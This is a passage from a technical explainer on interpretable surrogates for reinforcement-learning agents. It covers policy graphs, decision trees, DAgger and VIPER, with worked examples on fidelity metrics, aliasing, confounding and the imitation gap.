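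The full version favours coarse descriptions because they leave fewer outcomes to predict. For example, the 50 recordings at the onion dispenser have three outcomes, which occurred 36, 4 and 10 times. A graph that includes the partner's direction gives these recordings the probability 0.72³⁶ × 0.08⁴ × 0.2¹⁰. If the description omits the direction, the two outcomes of moving right become one, and the probability is 0.8⁴⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, which is about 440,000 times higher. Yet the two graphs predict the cook's actions equally well, and the coarser one contains less information.

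Discretisers can be compared fairly only if they predict the same thing. One can use only the action version, or add up the finer graph's probabilities for outcomes that the coarser graph merges. In the example, adding them gives 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, so the two graphs tie. One can also split the coarser graph's probability evenly among the eight partner directions it leaves out. Its 0.8 then becomes 0.1 for each outcome, and it scores clearly worse than the finer graph.

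Even the action version needs new episodes, because a finer description can never score worse than a coarser one on the log used for fitting. But new episodes can contain actions and transitions that are not in the graph, and just one of these makes the probability of the whole episode zero. One then has to replace the step's zero probability with a small number, and the choice of number can determine which description scores better. Each such step lowers the episode's log-probability by about 10 bits if the number is 0.001, and by about 20 bits if it is 0.000001.

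### Testing the world model

The world model deserves a test of its own, because the answers about intentions depend on it. The simplest test uses transitions from new episodes and counts how often the most probable next state is the one that followed:

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[s_{t+1} = most probable s′ given s_t and a_t]

A good baseline for next-state predictions is to predict that nothing changes, which will often be right if the agent spends much of its time waiting. One should also report the share of transitions for which the graph has no prediction. If the world is random, the mean log-probability of the actual next state is more informative than accuracy, because a model that correctly gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 will still pick the wrong outcome 40% of the time.

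These scores cover only the actions the original agent takes. Testing the rest of the world model requires trying other actions in the environment.

Small errors also compound over several steps. A surrogate that is 95% accurate per step, with independent errors, gets all ten steps of a prediction right only about 60% of the time. An intention value sums over many such paths, so it is worth checking directly in new episodes.

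World entropy is no substitute for this test, because it measures how certain the graph's predictions are and not whether they are correct.

### Uncertainty and size

The total entropy of a state is the sum of its action entropy and its world entropy, or the average number of bits needed to record what the agent does next and what follows. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a graph with zero entropy as perfect, with entirely reliable explanations, if it is built from enough observations. But entropy doesn't measure fidelity, because a faithful graph of an agent that acts at random should have high action entropy.

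For the whole graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues average the entropy over states, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. Their traffic-light example shows the problem with this average. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent earns a reward for moving up on green and a penalty for moving up on red, and no other move matters. It always moves up on green and left on yellow, and on red it moves left, right or down at random.

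| Discretiser | Action entropy | Share of the original's return |
|---|---|---|
| Merges red and yellow | 1.15 bits | 100% |
| Merges yellow and green | 0.95 bits | 9% |

These figures follow from the description of the example. The paper gives entropies of 0.89 and 0.71, which don't fit the stated shares but rank the discretisers in the same order. The second discretiser has the lower entropy but loses nearly all the return, because its stochastic surrogate seldom moves up on green. The decision on green is the only one that matters, but it comes up too rarely to affect the average entropy much. Liu and colleagues average over states without weighting them by visits. That would rank these two discretisers correctly (0.61 against 1.01 bits), but it gives a state the agent visited once as much weight as one it visited ten thousand times.

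A surrogate's size is a separate measure from how closely it matches the agent. For a graph, size can be measured by the number of nodes and edges, and also by the number of edges leaving a typical node, which a reader has to consider at one step. For a tree, the number of leaves measures the effort of reading the whole tree, and the depth measures the effort of following one decision. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, but explaining one action requires reading at most ten tests. For rules, the measures are the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. In an ordered list, the tenth rule applies only if the first nine don't, so its effective length includes the conditions of those nine rules.

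These counts are not directly comparable across model types. A node with ten predicates takes longer to read than a test of one number, and a graph contains a world model that a tree lacks. The counts are most useful for comparing models of the same type that use the same features.

### An evaluation on Atari games

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted decision trees to agents that played 13 classic video games. The agents used Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning method that estimates the future reward of each action from the screen's pixels.

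Sieusahai and Guzdial first turned the pixels into features that people can read. Their program treats the most common colour as the background and groups adjacent pixels of the same colour into objects, called sprites, each with a position and a velocity. The method needs no manual labelling, but it makes some odd objects. In Breakout, for example, the ball and the paddle have the same colour, so they merge into a new sprite when the ball bounces off the paddle. The researchers offer a proof that the grouping preserves all the information in the frame. This shows that the tree's input is rich enough, but not that a tree can use it well.

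They recorded 25 episodes per game, which began with 0 to 24 idle steps, and measured accuracy with a five-fold split, in which the tree learns from four fifths of the data and predicts the rest, five times over. They then tested the trees on episodes that began with 25 to 29 idle steps. They also ran a harder version with "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 whatever the agent chooses. The table shows the share of actions predicted correctly.

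| Game | Five-fold split | Unseen starts | Five-fold split, sticky | Unseen starts, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 66.9% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 13 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 82.3% | 81.7% |

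The accuracies are high for such a simple model. Boxing did badly partly because the fighters' moving arms keep producing new sprites. But the unseen starts may be a weak test, because the games have little randomness without sticky actions, and an episode with 25 idle steps may repeat much of one with 24. That might explain why the tree for Space Invaders did so much better on unseen starts. The version with sticky actions is more informative, and in it the accuracy for Asterix fell by 24 points. The two results for Asterix without sticky actions are identical down to the error margins, so one is probably a copying mistake.

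Sieusahai and Guzdial also report cross-entropy, the average of −ln P(a|s) over the original agent's actions. Cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, but for many of the games it adds no information beyond accuracy. In Demon Attack, the tree was wrong on 12.3% of steps and had a cross-entropy of 4.25, which is 12.3% of 34.5, or −ln(10⁻¹⁵), a value software often substitutes for −ln(0). The tree was probably so large that most of its leaves contained only one action, which made every mistake fully confident. The researchers used default settings, which don't limit the tree's depth, and they don't report how large the trees became. They show only the first three levels of the Breakout tree.

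Finally, they tested whether the features that affect the surrogate's choices also affect the agent's, this time using 100 trees together as the surrogate instead of one. They ranked the sprites by Shapley values, which divide a prediction's departure from the average among the features that caused it. They replaced the feature values of the top 10% of sprites with values from other states, tried 800 such replacements, and picked the one that most reduced the surrogate's support for its original choice. They did all this without using the agent. When they gave the agent the altered states, it changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms Pacman.

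This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because a surrogate could predict the right actions from the wrong features. However, the study has no comparison with swaps of randomly chosen or low-ranked sprites, and an agent might change its action after almost any disturbance of the picture. The Boxing results suggest this, since the agent changed its action 86% of the time even though the surrogate often predicted its actions wrongly.

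The surrogates also never played the games, so the study doesn't measure their return or how often they would agree with the agent in the states they would reach themselves. Even at 98.7% agreement, the figure for Kung Fu Master, a surrogate has only about a 7% chance of matching the agent on 200 decisions in a row, if disagreements are independent. Some disagreements would be harmless, but finding out how many requires letting the surrogate play.

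### Predicting actions from a causal graph

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) evaluates a different kind of graph, whose nodes are readable features, such as the number of barracks in a strategy game. An arrow from one feature to another means that changing the first is estimated to change the second if the other features stay the same. To find the arrows, the program fits a statistical model for each pair of features and keeps an arrow only if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

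To test fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action as a node in the graph and predicted it from the features whose arrows point to it, weighting stronger arrows more heavily. They recorded 200 episodes of trained agents and compared the predictions with those of a linear model and an ordinary decision tree.

| Task | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
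| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The plain tree did best on the simplest task, and the causal graph's lead was largest on the strategy game MicroRTS-Lite, which has the most features. But the researchers tested only cases in which the graph gives the action at least one cause. If those were 80% of all cases, an accuracy of 86% would mean a correct prediction in only 69% of all cases, so the share of usable cases should be reported with the accuracy. As in the Atari study, the test measures agreement on recorded states, without putting the surrogate in control.

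Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people can use the graph to predict what happens next. Eight experienced strategy-game players answered questions about the next few steps of a MicroRTS game. With the causal graph for the current situation, they got 8 out of 8 right. With earlier game states and Shapley values but no graph, they got 4 out of 8. The sample is tiny, and the researchers call the study exploratory. But it tests how well people can predict from the surrogate, which the formulas don't measure, and a surrogate can match the agent closely yet be too complicated for people to use this way.

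## What a thin world description or thin data cost

A surrogate agent can earn less reward than the original for three reasons. One is *aliasing*, where the discretiser merges situations that call for different actions into one state. The raw log contains the information that distinguishes them, but the description leaves it out. Another is that the original uses information the log never contained, such as an unsaved sensor reading or the agent's own memory. The last is that the log has too few recordings of a situation, or none.

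More data helps only when the surrogate has too few recordings. If the world description merges two situations, the graph's probabilities are averages over both, and more recordings only make those averages more precise. More recordings also can't recover information that was never logged. It therefore helps to find out which problem the surrogate has before recording more episodes.

### Five cells with one description

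Suppose an agent has to leave a short corridor by moving right in the first three cells and up in the last two. All five cells have the same description, and a move in the wrong direction hits a wall and changes nothing. The original agent makes no mistakes and gets out in five steps. Its log therefore has a single node, with "right" 60% of the time and "up" 40%.

The greedy surrogate always moves right. It matches 60% of the recorded actions, reaches the fourth cell and stays there for ever. The stochastic surrogate matches only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²), but it does get out. An action with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so

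expected steps = 3/0.6 + 2/0.4 = 5 + 5 = 10

The surrogate that agrees more often with the original never finishes, and the other takes twice as long as the original. Choosing better probabilities hardly helps, because even the best choice, moving right about 55% of the time, takes 9.9 steps. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from the world description.

The stochastic surrogate also benefits because hitting a wall does no harm. If a wrong move ended the episode, the surrogate would get out only about 3.5% of the time (0.6³ × 0.4²).

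A million recorded episodes would still give 60% and 40%. Adding one yes-or-no predicate, "wall to the right", would solve the problem with a single recorded episode.

The node's action entropy of 0.97 bits may indicate the problem, but an agent that chose at random in these proportions would have the same entropy. A designer who kept the raw log can check by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the action from the raw states in that node, then testing it on new episodes. If the tree predicts better than the node's own probabilities, the description is merging situations that the agent treats differently. Otherwise, the agent may be acting at random or using information missing from the log.

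### What aliasing does to the world model

Aliasing also distorts the graph's estimates of where actions lead. In each recorded episode the agent moves up twice, once from the fourth cell to the fifth and once from the fifth to the exit. In the graph, "up" therefore has a 50% chance of reaching the exit from anywhere in the corridor, and "right" always leads back to the same node.

Multiplying by the 40% chance of moving up gives a 20% chance of leaving at each step, so leaving should take five steps on average. This estimate is correct for the original agent at the start of the corridor, but wrong in the fifth cell, where the agent needs exactly one step. It is also wrong for the stochastic surrogate, which takes ten steps even though its choices come from this same graph.

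Using the graph to plan works even worse. According to the graph, the quickest way out is to move up every time, which should take two steps on average. An agent that did this would never leave the first cell. Moving up looks effective in the graph only because the original agent never tried it where it doesn't work.

### A hidden common cause

The same error occurs in a simpler task with no corridor. An agent sees a light that is red or green with equal probability. It presses the left button on red and the right button on green, and it always succeeds. Pressing the other button would fail.

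A graph without the colour has one node. It records that the agent presses each button half the time and succeeds after either one. But a surrogate that uses this graph succeeds only half the time, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. The stochastic surrogate presses left on half of the red lights and right on half of the green ones. The greedy surrogate always presses the same button, which is correct for one of the two colours.

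The colour is a hidden common cause: it determines both which button the agent presses and whether that button works. Statisticians call this *confounding*. The recorded success rate for "left" averages over the colours the agent saw when it pressed left, which were all red:

recorded: Σ P(colour | left) · P(success | left, colour) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

For a surrogate that can't see the light, the average has to run over the colours as they come:

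without seeing the colour: Σ P(colour) · P(success | left, colour) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The graph's 100% is correct for the original, which succeeds every time. It is false when applied to the surrogate, or when used to predict what would have happened if the original had pressed the other button. Montese's potential intention has the same weakness, because it uses the best action according to the world model. Here it would be 1 for an agent that can't see the light, although no such agent can succeed more than half the time.

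Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that policy graphs cannot answer counterfactual questions, which require a causal model as well as statistics. As the closest substitute, they suggest asking why the agent would take each of the two actions and comparing the answers, but they warn that this works badly if the agent rarely took one of them. The comparison can fail even with plenty of data. In the light example, each button accounts for half of the recordings, and both look perfect. Zhang and colleagues, whose graphs do have causal arrows, claim only that the graphs are faithful to behaviour over the collected trajectories.

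It helps to record presses made without regard to the colour. If the agent chose at random on 20% of its turns, the recorded success rate for "left" would fall from 100% to 90%, which is still far too high. Using only the random turns would give the correct 50%. Someone therefore has to make the agent choose at random on some turns and mark those turns in the log.

The same pattern can occur wherever an agent reacts to something the description omits. In the driving data without traffic-light colours, a graph could make driving through a light look safe, because the driver did it on green. A cook that enters a narrow passage only when its partner is elsewhere will produce a graph in which entering always works, unless the predicates include the partner's location.

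### The Overcooked experiment

Domenech i Vila and colleagues tested how much the partner predicates matter by running surrogates in five Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, they trained a pair of cooks for a million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Layout | Kitchen | Mean return of the originals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | one cramped room with one pot | 387.87 | 25.33 |
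| unident_s | two separate halves, each with everything needed | 757.71 | 53.03 |
| random0 | two separate halves that depend on each other | 395.01 | 54.43 |
| random1 | narrow corridors | 266.01 | 48.11 |
| random3 | narrow corridors around a longer counter | 62.50 | 5.00 |

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced the environment, a delivered soup earns 20 points. This study also gave 3 points for putting an onion in a pot, 3 for taking a dish and 5 for picking up soup, so a three-onion soup was worth 37 points in all. The pair in unident_s delivered at most about 20 soups per episode, and the pair in random3 fewer than two, so the surrogates in random3 had little successful behaviour to copy.

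The researchers built each graph from 1,500 episodes and tested its surrogates on 500 fixed random seeds. They compared four sets of predicates:

- D11 describes what the cook holds, the state of the pot and the directions to objects.
- D12 adds what the partner holds (held_partner).
- D13 adds the partner's location instead (partner_zone).
- D14 includes both.

With a greedy and a stochastic surrogate for each set, this made eight surrogates per kitchen.

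In simple and unident_s, the greedy surrogates consistently earned more than the originals, while the stochastic ones didn't. In random1, the greedy surrogates failed, but the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. In random0, where the cooks depend on each other, the surrogates needed partner_zone to do well. Elsewhere they could mostly do without information about the partner, although partner_zone raised the median return or made it more consistent in several cases.

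How often the surrogates entered unrecorded states helps explain why. The next table gives the range over the four predicate sets. Its last two columns show the negative log-likelihood of the original agents' episodes, where lower is better.

| Layout | Nodes, D11 | Nodes, D14 | Steps in unrecorded states, greedy | Steps in unrecorded states, stochastic | −log-likelihood, D11 | −log-likelihood, D14 |
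|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 475 | 1,734 | 0.0% | 0.3–1.3% | 880.1 | 1,042.0 |
| unident_s | 202 | 900 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.2% | 559.5 | 777.4 |
| random0 | 1,793 | 4,392 | 0.0–30.6% | 1.2–2.1% | 650.5 | 745.5 |
| random1 | 2,663 | 8,566 | 0.0–0.3% | 1.6–3.2% | 696.1 | 827.8 |
| random3 | 2,195 | 5,436 | 1.4–4.3% | 1.2–1.6% | 760.5 | 878.6 |

In random1, the greedy surrogates must have failed in recorded states, because they spent at most 0.3% of their steps in unrecorded ones. The stochastic surrogates spent up to ten times as large a share of their steps in unrecorded states and still did far better. The greedy surrogates' failure fits the corridor example, since always repeating the most common action could keep two cooks stuck in a kitchen where they can block each other. Domenech i Vila and colleagues similarly conclude that the greedy surrogates had lost fundamental parts of the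 original behaviour.

In random0, the greedy surrogate with D12 spent 30.6% of its steps in unrecorded states, probably because a poor description led it to places the original never went, rather than because of a shortage of data. It met only 37 such states. If its 500 test episodes had 400 steps each, it spent about 61,000 steps in them, or more than 1,600 per state, so it was probably stuck. Replacing held_partner with partner_zone reduced the share to less than 0.05%, with the same number of recorded episodes.

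Adding predicates can therefore improve coverage, the share of situations met in use that also occurred in the log, even though it spreads the recordings over more nodes. In simple, going from D11 to D14 more than tripled the number of nodes, but the share of the stochastic surrogate's steps in unrecorded states fell from 1.3% to 0.3%. In random1, that share rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, as expected with more nodes.

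A designer who relied on the likelihoods would have chosen the wrong description. D11 scored best in all five kitchens. In random0, adding partner_zone to D11 worsened the score from 650.5 to 710.9, even though the surrogates needed that predicate. This happened because the full likelihood is usually biased towards coarse descriptions. The researchers also replaced the zero probability of an unrecorded transition with the smallest probability in the graph, which differs between graphs.

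Domenech i Vila and colleagues recommend stochastic graphs for explanations because these surrogates mirrored the originals more consistently than greedy ones did. They say a greedy surrogate can either remove noise from the original's behaviour or stop working. Their results support this, but they trained only one pair of cooks per kitchen, so some of the differences between kitchens may reflect those particular cooks. They used 1,500 episodes every time, so the experiment can't show how much the surrogates would have improved with more data.

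### When the original sees more than the surrogate

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use a row of N doors to illustrate what happens when an imitation learner copies an expert that has more information. The first door opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. The others open without a code, but only one gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The door with the reward of 2 changes between episodes, but the expert knows which one it is and opens it at once.

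A learner that can't see which door is good will copy the expert by opening one of the free doors at random. Its expected return is

−2 · (N − 3)/(N − 1)

which is about −0.67 for four doors. It would do better to find out the code and earn 1 every time, but the expert never enters the code, so no number of recordings would contain an example. The log also confounds the world model. Every door the expert opened gave a reward of 2, so a policy graph without the missing information would predict a return of 2 for its surrogate.

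Weihs and colleagues proved a general result about such learners. Let f be the function that turns the full state into what the learner sees. If the learner can represent any policy based on f, the best imitation of the original policy π is

P(a|o) = E[π(a|S) | f(S) = o]

The learner averages the original agent's action probabilities over all states that f maps to the same description. For a policy graph, f is the discretiser, and counting actions at a node estimates this average. Aliasing and missing information therefore have the same mathematical effect, but a designer can undo aliasing by going back to the raw log.

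Their second example shows how slow an averaged policy can be. An agent starts in the middle of a line, and its goal is at one of the two ends, N steps away. The expert knows which end. The learner only sees cells within a distance i, and until it sees an end it moves left or right with equal probability. With N = 10 and i = 1, the average times to reach the goal work out as follows:

| Agent | Formula | Steps |
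|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows where the goal is | N | 10 |
| Best policy with the short view | 2N − i | 19 |
| Imitator that remembers an empty end | (N − i)² + N | 91 |
| Imitator without memory | 3(N − i)² + i | 244 |

The best policy with the short view walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there. The imitator wanders until it sees an end. If it has no memory, it starts wandering again after turning away from the empty end, because the middle of the line looks the same as before. A surrogate built only from the expert's log also wouldn't learn what to do at the empty end, because the expert never goes there.

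An experiment in *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for automated driving, tests what happens when the expert has information the learner lacks. A learner that couldn't see the goal outside its field of view copied an expert that always knew the goal's position. It failed to reach the best policy for its own limited view, as approximated with reinforcement learning. When expert and learner had the same view, whether full or partial, the learner quickly reached the maximum return. The mismatch therefore caused the failure, rather than the limited view itself.

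The same mismatch can make an explanation wrong. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a learner with only part of the expert's observations may draw wrong conclusions about the expert's policy. Someone reading a graph of the door expert would think it gambles and is extraordinarily lucky. If the agent had memory, they might mistake a consistent plan for indecision, because the same node leads to different actions at different times.

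Several methods reduce the loss in return, but they change the behaviour to do so. Weihs and colleagues have the learner imitate the expert only where it can reproduce the expert's actions, and train it on rewards everywhere else. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) combines demonstrations with prior assumptions about the rewards, so that the learner can explore in ways the expert never did. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) changes the expert, keeping its actions close to those of an expert without the extra information. This may make the expert perform worse, but the learner can copy it better.

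These methods suit someone who wants to replace an agent, but not someone who wants to explain it, because they create a new agent that behaves differently. Part of Weihs and colleagues' method would still be useful for explanation. To decide where to imitate, they train an auxiliary model to predict the expert's actions from the learner's observations. A surrogate's explanations deserve the least trust in situations where this model predicts badly.

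### Which situations can share a node

A discretiser has to merge situations, and most merging does no harm. Whether it does depends on what one wants to use the graph for. Let φ be the discretiser, and let x and y be any two raw states with the same description, φ(x) = φ(y). There are two conditions:

policy condition: π(a|x) = π(a|y) for every action a

world condition: P(φ(x′) = s′ | x, a) = P(φ(y′) = s′ | y, a) for every action a and next description s′

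Here x′ and y′ are the raw states that follow.

If the policy condition holds, averaging is harmless because the averaged numbers are all equal. With enough data, the stochastic surrogate then acts exactly as the original does in every state and has the same expected return. Even a completely wrong world model doesn't change this, because the surrogate doesn't use it to choose actions. Tormos and colleagues write, less formally, that policy graphs can approximate an opaque agent if the predicates are expressive enough.

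Under the world condition, the probabilities in the world model do not depend on who is acting. This rules out the confounding in the example with the light and makes it valid to multiply probabilities along a path. Planning and answering what-if questions both require this condition. If merged states must also give the same rewards, the condition is called *bisimulation*.

A description can be detailed enough to predict the agent's action but not what follows. In Overcooked, for example, a cook holding an onion might add it to a pot described as "waiting" whether the pot contains one onion or two, so merging the two cases affects only the prediction of what happens next. A surrogate with this description could play well even though the graph wrongly predicts when the soup will be ready.

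An equal return doesn't prove that either condition holds. In the traffic-light example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the agent acted differently on red and yellow, but merging the two colours didn't lower the return because those differences didn't affect the reward.

In practice, the policy condition will hold only approximately. Suppose the action probabilities of any two merged states differ by at most δ, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The surrogate's probabilities then differ from the original's by at most δ in every state, because they average the original's probabilities over the merged states. The loss over T steps is at most T²δ, because small disagreements add up. This bound is cautious, but calculating it doesn't require running the surrogate.

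Automatic methods differ in how strictly they meet the policy condition. The algorithm in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* first sorts states by action, so it meets the condition exactly for a deterministic agent. CAPS, the clustering method of Liu and colleagues, allows some aliasing if that reduces the number of regions enough.

### Too few recordings

When the description is good enough, the remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which can fall a lot between 5 recordings and 50. If a cook moves right 80% of the time and interacts otherwise, a greedy surrogate built from 5 recordings picks the wrong action about 6% of the time, while one built from 50 practically never does.

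Some nodes can have few recordings even when the average is high. The log of 600,000 steps gives an average of about 1,260 recordings per node for the smallest graph of simple and 70 for the largest graph of random1, but the agent spends most of its time in a few common states. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 episodes has a 22% chance of being absent from all 1,500 episodes in the log, and recording it 50 times would take about 50,000 episodes.

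*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) uses the term "imitation gap" for the return lost in learning from a limited number of recorded episodes:

gap = V(original) − E[V(surrogate)]

V is the expected return, and E is the average over all the logs that the same number of episodes could have produced. This differs from a gap in information. One useful check is to split the log, build a graph from each part, and see how much the surrogates' returns vary. A wide spread means the result depends on which episodes happened to be in the log.

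Another check is to build graphs from 100, 500 and 1,500 episodes and compare the returns of their stochastic surrogates. If the return is still rising towards the original agent's, more recordings will probably help. If it has levelled off well below that, the problem is more likely the description or information missing from the log. The surrogates in the corridor would level off immediately, either taking ten steps to get out or never getting out.

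Some states never appear in recordings of the original agent, however long, because only the surrogate's mistakes lead to them. DAgger, a method Weihs and colleagues mention, fills these gaps by collecting the expert's choices in such states and retraining the learner on them. For a policy graph, this means running the surrogate, giving the original agent each situation the surrogate encounters, and adding the original's choices to the counts. This requires access to the original agent, and if the description is too thin, it only adds more recordings to nodes that are already aliased.

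### What the remedies cost a reader

Adding a predicate makes every node's description longer and usually adds nodes. The two partner predicates have 40 combinations, but many never occur, so the Overcooked graphs grew only 2.4 to 4.5 times. That is still a lot to read, since even in one graph without partner predicates, the explanation of when the cook interacts listed 159 states. Adding a predicate only at nodes that merge different behaviour, as a decision tree does, would limit the growth, but the reader would then have to track which nodes use which predicates.

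An extra predicate can also mislead if the original agent can't perceive what it describes. The survey of imitation learning points out that a learner may record more than its expert senses. For example, if the log includes a partner behind a wall, a graph may link the cook's actions to that partner. The link may help predict those actions, but it can't be the reason for them because the cook couldn't have seen the partner.

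Adding memory to the description is riskier than it seems. Suppose the corridor's description includes the previous action instead of "wall to the right". The original agent always moves right at the node "no previous action", moves right two times out of three at "previous action right", and always moves up at "previous action up". The stochastic surrogate's average agreement with the log rises from 52% to 73%.

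But the surrogate now often fails. If it wrongly moves up in the second or third cell, it hits the wall. Because its previous action is now "up", it always moves up again and never leaves the cell. It gets out only if it moves right in both cells, with probability (2/3)², or 44%. Without memory, it always got out eventually. The previous action was a reliable guide in the original's log because the original made no mistakes, but it stops being reliable once the surrogate makes one.

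Counting the steps since the start would give each of the five steps in this corridor its own node, so the greedy surrogate would copy the original exactly. But a reader would learn that the agent moves up after three steps, not that it moves up when it reaches a wall. In a corridor one cell longer, the surrogate would fail at the fourth step.

Recording more episodes is the easiest remedy for the reader because it adds no new terms, though it can add nodes as rare states enter the log. A reader can hide rarely visited nodes when looking at the graph, but those nodes should stay in the surrogate, where they may be needed.

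## Other transparent models: trees, state machines and programs

A policy graph has a node for every combination of predicate values in the log, so each new predicate can enlarge the whole graph. Other kinds of surrogate avoid this problem, but most represent only the policy, and the better ways of fitting them require more than a log. Besides trees and graphs, Saulières lists five surrogates that are programs, two that are sets of rules and two that are equations.

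### Decision trees

Each test in a decision tree compares one feature of the state, such as the ball's position in Pong, with a threshold. The fitting algorithm chooses these tests from the recorded states. It starts with all the states in one group, tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that best separates the original agent's actions. It then repeats this within each resulting group, so a feature can appear in one branch and nowhere else.

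A decision tree assigns every possible state to a leaf, so a tree that runs as an agent always has an action to take. This is convenient, but it makes a lack of data harder to notice than in a policy graph, where the current state may have no node.

Trees also work less well when the action depends on several features at once. Suppose an agent pushes right whenever the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive. The boundary between "left" and "right" is a diagonal line, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate it with a staircase of many small splits. *Oblique* trees test weighted sums of features instead, so they need fewer tests, but each test is harder to read.

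### DAgger

The simplest way to get a tree is to fit it to a log of the original agent, a method called behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how this can fail in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A human drove, and a simple model learned to steer from the recordings. Recording more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained hardly any examples of recovering from a mistake.

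Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Run the original agent, record the states and its actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Find out which action the original agent would take in each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data, and fit a new surrogate to the whole set.
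5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and keep the surrogate that does best in a final test.

The surrogate's actions determine which states enter the data, but the original agent always supplies the actions the surrogate learns from. For example, if a surrogate cook gets stuck in front of a counter, the next data set will contain many states in front of that counter, each paired with the action the original agent would take there.

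On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Ross and colleagues also tested Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A learner trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before it reached them. With DAgger, the learner covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units of an average stage. These early experiments used linear models rather than trees, but DAgger works with any kind of model, and researchers still use it to fit trees.

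Policy graphs and behaviour cloning need only a log of the agent's behaviour, but DAgger needs the original agent and an environment in which to run the surrogate.

### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements with the original agent alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this leads to much larger trees than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a step before each fit. It draws a new training set from the collected examples, and the probability of drawing an example is proportional to the weight of its state:

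weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the return the original agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its usual policy from state s onward. The weight is therefore how much expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action in that state.

Suppose the soda-can robot also detects whether anyone is nearby, and a log of 100 steps contains three kinds of situation. The costs are invented.

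| Situation | Steps | Original agent's action | Cost of the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High charge, nobody nearby | 70 | search | 0.5 |
| High charge, someone nearby | 20 | wait | 0.5 |
| Low charge, nobody nearby | 10 | recharge | 3 |

Suppose also that the tree can contain only one test. If it tests whether someone is nearby, its best policy is to wait when someone is and search when no one is. This policy is wrong on the 10 low-charge steps, so the tree agrees with the original 90% of the time. If it tests the charge instead, it recharges when the charge is low and searches when it is high. That is wrong on the 20 steps with someone nearby, which lowers the agreement to 80%, so an ordinary fit picks the test for people.

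The weighted errors add up to 10 × 3 = 30 for the first tree and 20 × 0.5 = 10 for the second. Low-charge steps make up 40% of VIPER's new training set instead of 10%, so VIPER picks the test for charge. The robot then no longer runs its battery flat. But the tree matches the original agent less often, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know when the robot waits for people.

A weakness of the weight is that it depends on the worst action rather than the action the tree would take. A tree that waited when the charge was low would do little harm, but VIPER would still give each of those steps a weight of 3 points.

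Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example. An agent in a row of states can walk left and turn off just before the end to collect a large reward, or walk right to the far end for a slightly smaller one. A surrogate that always moves left agrees with the original agent, which takes the left route, at every step except the turn, but earns nothing. A surrogate that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. Counting disagreements favours the first surrogate, while adding up the reward lost at each one favours the second.

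VIPER needs the values Q(s,a) as well as the original agent's actions. Some agents learn these values, and for those that don't, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to each action. This measures how much more likely the agent is to take its usual action than another, which may differ from how much reward it would lose by taking the wrong one.

### What VIPER's trees achieved

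In the Atari game Pong, the original agent was a deep Q-network that always won by the maximum of 21 points. The trees received the positions and motion of the ball and the paddle, extracted from the images. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Going from a score of 20 to a perfect score, one point higher, requires a tree six times as large. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, but explaining a single move takes at most 16 tests.

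A tree with only 3 nodes (one test and two leaves) got a perfect score on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move right. The hardest task was half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. A tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 on it, compared with 4,189 for the original network. That is only about 4% lower, but the tree is too large for anyone to read.

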